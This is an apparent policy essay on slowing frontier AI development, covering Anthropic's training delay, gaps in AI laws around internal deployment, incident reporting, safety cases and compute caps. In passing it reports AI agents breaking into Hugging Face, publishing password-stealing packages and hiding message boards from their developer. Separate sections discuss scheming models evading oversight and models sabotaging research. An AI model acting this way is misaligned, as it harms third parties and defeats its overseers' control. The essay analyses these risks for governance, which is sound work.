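Amodei (2026) wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had come to favour a slower pace because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and safety work needed time to keep up. He thought that even one or two extra years before the most critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

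Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects stopping altogether. He thinks a halt is infeasible and would forgo great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In his view, the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, and the right choices can make it very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

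Amodei also expects Anthropic's example to spread. When someone joins because of one of its responsible practices, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that it has a drawback, since the leading company has the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

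Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the CEO's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a fair measure of what Anthropic might lose commercially, but the AI Futures Project's figure of two or three days is a much better guide to how much later anyone will build a dangerous model.

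### The objection that it is too little

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, did the simplest calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He calls this optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress during each wait. Gould and Bostock found a delay of 37 days, less than half as long, which suggests he was right.

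Gould and Bostock find that the proposals would fall short of Amodei's own aim of gaining an extra year or two. If the delay kept growing in proportion to their 60-day result, postponing superintelligence by a year would take a waiting period of about 174 days, and diminishing returns would make it longer. A compute cap might achieve a one-year delay sooner. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would be enough.

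Lifland welcomes the waiting period, partly because it lets a company practise a technique it may need later. But he thinks researchers need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Forethought's Avi Parrack is less worried about the lead. He argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which slower research would not give away. If he is right, Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a reason to keep chips from them, but a weaker reason to keep the wait as short as 14 days.

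In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the measures. He argues that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic draws its rivals into both races, and he considers its best practices "woefully inadequate". He points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's leaders would answer that a rival would take its place. Irving describes a pause that meets much of this objection. A company would stop its frontier training runs, perhaps along with smaller experiments on capabilities, and move the staff to alignment and products. If no other company paused, it would resume. It would risk part of its lead, but it wouldn't permanently give up competing. Anthropic's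 training delay and staff transfers resemble a mild version of this, though the company has kept most of its research going.

### Who has to decide in January

The training delay easily passes the first three of the four tests. Anthropic's leaders chose it knowingly, a few of them were enough to decide it, and they did say no to a training run they had planned. It does badly on the fourth, at least when measured in days.

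The waiting period is harder to classify. It gives everyone a date to watch and will affect every new generation of models for as long as Anthropic keeps it, but nobody has to make a choice when the 14 days are up. The model goes into research unless someone objects, so the burden of proof falls on the person who wants to stop, as it did on Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch. Tests during the wait could reveal a reason to object, and two weeks is much longer than the one evening those engineers had. It may still be too short to find faults that appear only when a model works for weeks or when many copies work together.

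Pretraining is different because Anthropic has to decide whether to begin. CyberScoop quotes Amodei's promise to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The 2023 policy was supposed to settle such questions with test results and a written list of safeguards. In January, the decision will depend on how satisfied Anthropic's leaders are, while their competitors keep training.

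## Laws that attach duties to a moment

In January, Anthropic's leaders will judge for themselves whether the company is ready to start pretraining. A law can assign such a judgement to someone outside the company. It can specify which event requires a decision, who makes it, and what happens if that person does nothing. The history of American drug licensing shows that the rule for inaction can matter a great deal.

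### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

In September 1960 the drug company William S. Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a sleeping pill called Kevadon. Its active ingredient was thalidomide, which a German company had been selling since 1957. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

Under a 1938 law, Merrell could start selling the pill after 60 days unless the FDA objected. If the FDA found the application incomplete, the company had to send more evidence and the 60 days began again. Kelsey and two colleagues thought many of the doctors' reports read more like testimonials than studies. The drug also made people sleepy but not laboratory animals, so animal tests might reveal little about its effects on people. In November, shortly before the deadline, Kelsey told Merrell that its evidence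 was inadequate.

Merrell had planned to launch thalidomide in March 1961, and its representatives contacted Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, about fifty times. In February she read a doctor's letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients whose hands and feet had gone numb after months on the drug. That spring she asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy. She had seen no reports of birth defects, but she thought a drug that damaged adults' nerves might also harm a fetus.

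In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug within days. The next March, Merrell withdrew its application to sell it in the United States. Worldwide, more than 10,000 babies were born with such injuries.

To keep thalidomide off the American market, Kelsey had to object before each of several deadlines. Suppose an official has to object six times and misses one deadline in twenty. The chance of meeting all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so an unsafe drug would have about a one-in-four chance of going on sale because of a missed deadline. Congress removed that risk in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. Companies had to show that the drug was effective as well as safe.

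Licensing suits drugs partly because a drug stays the same. The tablets in a pharmacy contain the same compound as those in the trials, so the trial results apply to them. A reviewer can also refuse a drug without proving harm. Kelsey could refuse thalidomide without knowing that it caused birth defects, because Merrell had to supply evidence that it was safe.

Her refusal also held until 1998, when the FDA approved thalidomide under strict controls for a painful complication of leprosy. The refusal protected Americans even though dozens of other countries had allowed the drug, because pills sold in Germany rarely reached American patients. Refusing to license an AI model would protect a country less, because people abroad could build a similar model and use it against targets anywhere.

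The drug law protected people less well before and after approval. Before and during Kelsey's review, Merrell gave about 2.5 million tablets, nominally for research, to more than a thousand doctors, who passed them on to some 20,000 patients. The company did not have to tell the FDA about such trials beforehand. At least 17 American children were born with thalidomide injuries, some after their mothers had taken pills from abroad. The 1962 amendments and the rules that followed required companies to show the FDA their plans before testing a drug on people.

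Approval also depends on what trials can detect. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale.

### What starts a duty for AI developers

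No law in Europe or the United States yet requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared three laws and one American bill as they stood in January. Here is where they stood by December.

| Law | What starts a duty | Does internal use count? | Regular reports | Who can block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
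| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 | Putting a model on the EU market. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | Probably, if the company builds the model into a system it uses in the EU | A detailed report at launch, then updates after material changes and at least every six months for a company's most capable models | The Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model already on the market |
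| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Release, or a decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company | Yes, but the law does not define "extensively" | A summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | The same as in California, plus registration before developing or operating a frontier model in the state | Yes, with the same undefined term | The same summaries every three months; registration every two years | Nobody |
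| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 and still not law | Release outside the company. Developers must also hand over code, data and weights on request | Arguably, but with no means of enforcement | Yearly updates from the Energy Department to Congress | The bill forbids release by a developer that does not take part in testing |

The European rule about 10²⁵ operations can start a duty while a model is still in training. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, but a company can predict it before training begins, and nobody has to interpret a test result. A decision to use a model "extensively" is much harder to date, because a few engineers may try it first and the whole company may depend on it a year later.

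New York came closest to enacting a law that could forbid a model's release. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and made the text closely follow California's.

The federal bill would ban a developer from releasing a model only if the developer failed to hand over everything the Energy Department asked for. A company that complied could release a model that had done badly in the department's tests, unless Congress later added a licensing rule.

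### Three gaps around internal use

Kwon and Casper think the design of these laws comes from product safety, where a company finishes a product, sells it and only then exposes people to its risks. But a company may use a model in its own research and never sell it. Internal models may also have weaker safeguards than released ones. Developers often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own staff, and internal models may be able to change code or launch training runs.

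The first gap Kwon and Casper describe is uncertainty about which systems a law covers. The EU's Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of a commercial model should not qualify. Their reading is reasonable, but no court has tested it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, LawAI, a group that studies AI law, is less confident that the Act covers models a company uses only internally.

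Fixed assessments also fit poorly with models that keep changing. Kelsey didn't face this problem, because Merrell's tablets remained the same drug after the application. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further each day and connecting it to more tools. By March the system can do much more, but if the company regards each change as minor, it has nothing new to disclose. The European code requires a new assessment when a change undermines the earlier safety argument, but the developer usually judges whether that has happened.

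Quarterly summaries also leave long gaps. A company could finish training a model the day after sending one, wait the 14 days Anthropic has adopted, and then use the model in its research for about eleven weeks before the next was due.

The last gap is in what regulators can find out. Customers, journalists and rivals notice problems in a released model, but outsiders may not know that an internal one exists. Under the federal bill, the Energy Department could ask for a model's weights, but it would first have to know that the model existed and who had it. New York's register will list developers but not their models. California's emergency services office receives summaries but cannot independently check them. For a model that never leaves the company, European officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. By contrast, American nuclear regulators station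 inspectors inside power plants.

Kwon and Casper suggest two better triggers. A duty could begin when a system gains access to sensitive infrastructure or does work the company relies on. This matches the danger closely, but regulators would depend on the company to report it. Or a duty could begin after a model has used a set amount of computing power in operation. Regulators could check that more easily, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

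The amount of computing seems the better starting point. If a duty depended on judgement, companies and regulators could end up in court over disagreements like the one about Anthropic's research threshold.

### Which incidents companies must report

Laws can also attach a duty to an accident. This works only if the legal definition of an accident matches what goes wrong, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that the match was poor.

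OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the wording of the Act clearly required it to. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death, damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects, and the agents broke nothing physical. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

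The Act also may not cover the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack. LawAI thinks the duty to report arose more naturally from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Once Sol brought the incident under the Act, a useful report also had to describe the prototype. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the incident to the AI Office.

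Two other incidents suggest that this uncertainty matters. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health site.

California's definition is narrower in most respects. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident apply only after someone has been physically harmed or, in one case, after at least $1 billion in damage, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign government had stolen a frontier model's weights. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, which a developer can seldom judge with confidence. The company has 15 days to report an incident with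 a "short and plain" description, while New York will allow 72 hours. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes, including a definition that covers loss of control. LawAI proposes a list of observable events, such as an attack a model carries out on its own, a model's escape from its developer's controls, or the theft of weights. Companies would have to report each event, whether or not anyone was hurt, as well as near misses, and keep the evidence for five years. The state could compel testimony and publish its findings.

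A list of events makes it easier to tell when the duty arises, but a company can still report only what it notices. OpenAI, for example, missed its agents' unsanctioned message boards for about two months. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

### Promises in Washington

Federal action in 2026 consisted mostly of requests and voluntary commitments. President Donald Trump signed an executive order giving the government a larger role in AI, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted it to make testing mandatory.

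On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA. The two-page accord, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
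- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Unlike most of the laws, the accord plainly covers training. It also asks companies to keep their models from breaking into other people's systems, something models from several signatories had recently done. But Mascellino notes that it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that found a serious fault would have to tell its board committee, but no outsider could stop it from going ahead.

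The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the accord is most useful for getting several rivals to make the same public promise. This makes it harder for any of them to cite competition as a reason for having no outside auditor.

### What Amodei wants in law

Amodei's own proposals changed quickly during the year. He had earlier favoured laws that only made companies disclose their safety practices, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block or deter the release of a dangerous model. It compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before an airline may fly them.

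*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's accompanying framework, would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

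By the end of November, Amodei wanted the law to apply much earlier in a model's development. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step as well as a release. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The proposal also includes the waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, and rules to block models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their abilities.

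Of these proposals, this one comes closest to the 1962 drug law. If an official could refuse permission, starting pretraining and first using a model internally would become go/no-go decisions, even at companies whose leaders would rather not have them.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not think obeying an AI law should protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

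### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has already begun one part of this voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its conclusions. Anthropic wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as its own staff do. It also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine.

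Regulators cannot ask about a model they have never heard of, but an evaluator who sees the company's internal plans can learn that a new model exists before anyone puts it to use. The evaluator can also notice gradual changes that a quarterly summary would miss.

In September Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

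METR's first big assessment supports Karpf's point about penalties. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR also listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are much better than silence because they show readers how much they are relying on METR's word. But when Anthropic dropped part of the planned assessment midway, METR could only report the fact, whereas a bank supervisor could have insisted that the work be finished.

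### How much discretion officials should have

A power to block training would give officials wide discretion. Kelsey ruled on one application at a time, but an agency that watched a company's research continuously could intervene at any point. It might do so because a minister disliked the company or a rival had better connections in government.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that this worry is realistic. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law and excluded it from the department's supply chain. LawAI traces that law to fears that foreign governments would exploit products from companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei. A federal judge in California concluded that the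 government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. An appeals court in Washington nevertheless upheld the exclusion, reading the law as covering "any person", whether or not they have bad intent. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Officials may also lack the knowledge to use their power well. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often do, and that their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective as a result. Drug regulation has had this problem. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. Other researchers doubted how much of the fall the law had caused, since fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. Still, the public blames an official who approves a harmful drug far more readily than one who delays a useful drug, and AI regulators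 would face the same pressure to delay.

Limiting the government to decisions about release would reduce its discretion, but those decisions come too late for some of the most serious risks. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face would never have come up for a release decision. And if a company applied to release a model only after using it to build several successors, a refusal would not undo what its staff had learned or stop them from using the models they already had.

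Amodei would limit the power to a few named risks, protect companies from political favouritism and require a defined procedure. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because nobody can measure the risks well yet. He would still give the government the power, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

The law Kelsey worked under offers a better way to limit discretion. It left the conclusion about thalidomide to her but confined her to a particular product and a stated question, and a company that disagreed with the FDA could ask for a hearing and then go to court. A law could likewise let an AI agency rule only when a company proposed to start a large training run or deploy a new model, and require the agency to give its reasons in writing. Embedded evaluators could watch for changes between rulings and request a new one if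 a model had changed substantially. Officials would still make mistakes, but courts could see what they had decided and why.

The number of rulings would be manageable. If six companies each trained five frontier models a year, an agency would have to rule on 30 training runs and 30 internal deployments, or 60 cases a year. For comparison, the FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs in a typical year. But the FDA aims to complete a standard review in about ten months, and frontier developers now release a model every two or three months. A review that slow would set a company back three to five models.

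An AI agency would therefore have to work much faster, and the law would need a rule for reviews the agency could not finish in time. One proposed framework would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation was late. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

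That is weaker than the 1938 law, under which Kelsey could say no. It also gives developers little reason to want a well-staffed evaluator, since they can release their models when the deadline passes. Drug companies had to wait for the FDA, and in 1992 they agreed to pay fees so that it could hire more reviewers.

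## Safety cases and limits on the rate of research

An agency with only weeks to rule on a model would need a safety case, in which the company explains why the model is safe enough in a way that officials can check. In November 2026, people who all wanted AI to advance more slowly disagreed about whether to control the pace through safety cases or by having companies do less research.

### What goes into a safety case

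Engineers wrote safety cases long before AI companies did. In 1988 explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators show in writing how they controlled the main dangers on each platform. British regulations made this compulsory in 1992 and barred operators from running a platform unless the safety regulator had accepted the platform's safety case.

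A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement such as "this model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon". The context specifies the model version, tools, users and safeguards for which the claim should hold. The evidence is test results and other records. The argument explains why the claim follows from the evidence, and it is usually the hardest part to get right. Suppose ten amateurs use the model for a month and none of them makes progress towards a weapon. That result supports the claim only if they tried hard and real attackers would have no better help.

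A developer can't write the claim or the context of a safety case without knowing what decision the case is for. The same model may be safe enough for fifty supervised employees to use but far too dangerous to release for download. The decision also gives the case its force, because the developer can't go ahead until somebody accepts the case.

The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a military reconnaissance aircraft, for about thirty years before the manufacturer, BAE Systems, began to prepare a safety case for it, and kept flying it during the work. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had treated it as paperwork, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.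 An AI company writing a safety case for a model that its staff already used every day would be tempted to make the same assumption.

### Showing that a model cannot scheme

A model schemes if it secretly pursues aims that its developers don't want. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness", which sets out a safety case against scheming.

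| Part | Google DeepMind's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming |
| Context | The model in real deployment |
| Argument | A successful schemer has to understand its own situation and get around oversight, so a model that can do neither is not dangerous in this way |
| Evidence | Results of 11 tests of situational awareness and 5 of stealth |

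The situational awareness tests check whether a model can work out facts about itself and its surroundings and use them to reach a goal. The stealth tests check whether it can get around oversight, for instance by noticing when someone is checking its work. None of the frontier models that Phuong and colleagues tested had worrying levels of either ability.

This type of argument doesn't require knowing the model's goals, but it stops working once models improve enough to pass the tests. The developer then has to show that the model doesn't scheme even though it could, or that safeguards would catch it if it did.

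Outside researchers who reviewed the case in 2026 could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, Phuong and colleagues published their paper in May, and Google made the model generally available in June. These dates don't settle the question, because the company may have had the results long before May and may have relied on them for both releases or for neither. If it relied on them for neither, the paper is still useful research, but the case did not constrain either release.

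### Keeping a case up to date

"Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI" (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, proposes that developers revise a safety case as the system changes, a method adapted from self-driving cars. Developers attach a measurable indicator to each important claim and set a limit for it. If the indicator passes the limit, software flags the parts of the argument that depend on it, and people decide whether the case still holds.

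A hypothetical company has accepted a safety case like Google DeepMind's for a coding model, after tests in which single copies worked alone for up to four hours. In March the company trains the model further on long projects, and the model passes a stealth test it used to fail. The company should reopen the case at once, because the evidence has changed and an indicator has recorded the change. In April an engineer lets the copies share a file of notes so that they don't repeat one another's work. The context has changed, because the copies can now help one another, but no indicator has moved, because the model is the same and each copy gets the same scores as before when tested alone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had found a channel of this kind for themselves.

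A series of small changes can also escape review. Suppose the company reopens its safety case only if a new version scores at least 10% better than the one before. Ten updates of 9% each would pass without review, and together they would multiply the score by about 2.4. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they judged each damaged O-ring against the damage they had already accepted. The proposal by annawang for a testing period before internal use avoids this mistake by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed the testing period.

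Another obstacle, according to the same proposal, is that faults may take longer to find as models improve, so testing periods may have to grow just as companies are releasing models more often. Outside checks, such as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, are already slow compared with the pace of releases. A company can move faster by revising its own safety case, but then it usually decides for itself whether a change matters.

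### Whether to wait for the danger

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that favouring it is much easier than defending any of the flawed ways to do it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes conditional from unconditional pacing. Under conditional pacing, a company slows down only if something happens, such as a bad risk assessment, while under unconditional pacing it keeps to a fixed limit regardless of test results.

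In August the AI Futures Project had thought that a conditional system was best in principle. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and could move faster when they had a strong safety case. But the system would take longer to prepare than a simple limit on computing, and an incompetent or malicious government could more easily misuse it.

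In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the project's blog on 30 November, Westover (2026) argues against using such a system now. Westover considers a rule under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its argument for deploying a model unconvincing, and compares relying on such a rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may not work as well as expected.

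Westover's point holds even if auditors could identify every dangerous deployment. Thieves could still take the company's methods, or a model too dangerous to deploy, and use them elsewhere. A promise to stop later also does little to convince rivals, whereas a company that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, shows that it is serious. A sudden halt may also leave governments too little time to negotiate an agreement.

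Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Such a case would need strong evidence, which is hard to get. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a capable model is scheming, and want to lower it to 1%. The odds of scheming must fall from 1:4 to 1:99, so the evidence has to be about 25 times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. If every honest model passes a test and half of the scheming ones do too, a pass is only twice as likely from an honest model, and lowers the chance of scheming only to about 11%. Repeating the test would add little, because a model that could fool the testers once could probably do it again.

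If auditors insisted on proof, as Kelsey did with thalidomide, companies without a good argument could not deploy their most capable models. Westover instead expects that auditors with no agreed method would make unprincipled judgements under great pressure to let progress continue, and that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The Nimrod example gives this prediction some support, though auditors would be in a stronger position than the people Haddon-Cave investigated if the law kept a model out of use until they accepted its safety case. Westover also concedes that the system could instead pause progress for too long.

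### One decision about thousands of experiments

A compute cap does not require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. Lifland calls it the limit on research that the AI Futures Project is "most excited about". Larsen and Dean illustrate it with an imaginary company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, including safety. In their slower version, the share for capability research falls to 19%, while the share for customers rises to 51% and the share for other research to 11%.

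They expect a 15% cap to produce a year's delay, which they think would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement. They published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

A simple formula suggests how strongly the cap would act at first. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Greenblatt:

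*progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45*

If the imaginary company cut capability research from 64% to 15% of its computing power, that research would have 15/64, or 23%, of the computing power it had before. With the same amount of labour, progress would fall to 0.23^0.45, or about 52%, of its old rate. But AI agents do part of the labour, and they run on the same chips. If labour fell by as much as computing power, progress would fall to 23% of its old rate. The true figure is probably between the two, and moves closer to 23% as agents do more of the work.

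Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, whereas METR attributed about 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli's estimate allows for the fact that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for their experiments. The lower estimate makes limits on research computing more attractive. Tadepalli is inferring what Anthropic did from what a sensible company would do, so Anthropic's records could show that the estimate is wrong.

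A cap on the share of computing power also allows more research as the company builds more data centres. If the company's total doubled every year, a 15% share would, after about two years, provide as much computing power as the 64% that capability research gets today. That would still be less than a quarter of what capability research would have had without the cap. One of Westover's suggestions, a limit of 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026, would not rise with the total.

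Setting a cap on the rate of research is a go/no-go decision, even though the cap governs small steps. A legislature or a board would debate a number and vote on it, and the limit would then apply to thousands of experiments that no committee would discuss separately. The cap would slow research, but the company could still choose which experiments to run, including dangerous ones.

### Caps and deployment lags

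Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment to moving computing power away from research. He mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessments, in which the company would not use a model internally if it failed its assessment. Unlike a cap, such a block can treat safe and dangerous models differently. But it depends on an assessment good enough to tell them apart, and Westover doubts anyone can produce one.

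A fixed delay avoids this problem. Two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), answered Hubinger on 24 November with *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, which compares a cap with two simple rules. Under a deployment lag, a company may do AI research only with models that are at least a certain age, or that are no more capable than those it had that long ago. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a fixed level of capability. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a very short lag. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had suggested nine months, and Westover suggests six.

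A cap works immediately because researchers lose computing power on the first day. A lag takes effect more slowly, but elifland and romeo credit it with long-term and structural benefits. One benefit, which Lifland and colleagues had described in August, is that a lag delays the point when models doing the research are able to sabotage it or align their successors to themselves. A cap slows the research but lets the newest model do it.

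Overall, elifland and romeo rate caps "similarly good or slightly better", but warn that this judgement could easily change. Leaving politics aside, the best policy would combine the two. If only one is politically feasible, they would push for that one. This fits the formula for leverage, since when two limits would have about the same effect, the chance of adoption decides where to put the effort.

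### Hidden chips and mislabelled research

Someone has to check compliance with any of these limits. Larsen and Dean propose that a company record every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what data it used. The company would then label each job as capability research or something else and publish the totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Each report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had labelled as something other than capability research.

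Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think they could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

Whether a project counts as capability research is easier to dispute than the number of chips it uses. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer, but they accept that there are many edge cases. A company could gradually relabel projects without anybody lying. The August proposal would instead require companies to spend a minimum share on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. An auditor would not have to decide what counted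 as safety, and a company would gain little by hiding capability research in work that its rivals could read.

A lag has these problems too. Lifland points out that a company could run a forbidden model on chips that auditors didn't know about. It could also have its public model do the research and bring the results back in, or use a rival's public model. Auditors would therefore need to account for the company's chips under a lag as well as under a cap.

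Small experiments are harder to limit. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically, since about half of the improvements would have been possible with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster that small would be easy to hide. But the study covered only ideas that worked. Developers also have to test ideas that fail, and a company with a quarter of its former computing power can test fewer. The cap would probably slow discovery most where experiments need a lot of computing power, and Barnett found that among the improvements that did, the amount required was doubling every year.

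### What rivals and customers would lose or gain

If a cap applied only to American companies, China could catch up. Parrack thinks America could slow down and stay ahead because it has nine times as much computing power. Suppose America has nine units and China has one. Under a 15% cap, American companies would use 1.35 units for capability research. If China devoted 64% of its computing power to the same purpose, it would use 0.64 units, less than half as much. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips. If four American companies split the 1.35 units equally, each would have about 0.34, less than the pooled Chinese effort. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American companies would give Chinese ones less to copy or steal.

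Customers would gain at first. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, customers' share of computing power rises from 19% to 51%, so they could run existing models far more. But they would get better models later. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety work more time but delays better models. Gan finds that if finishing the transition to advanced AI would improve services enough, taking computing power from customers alone does less harm overall.

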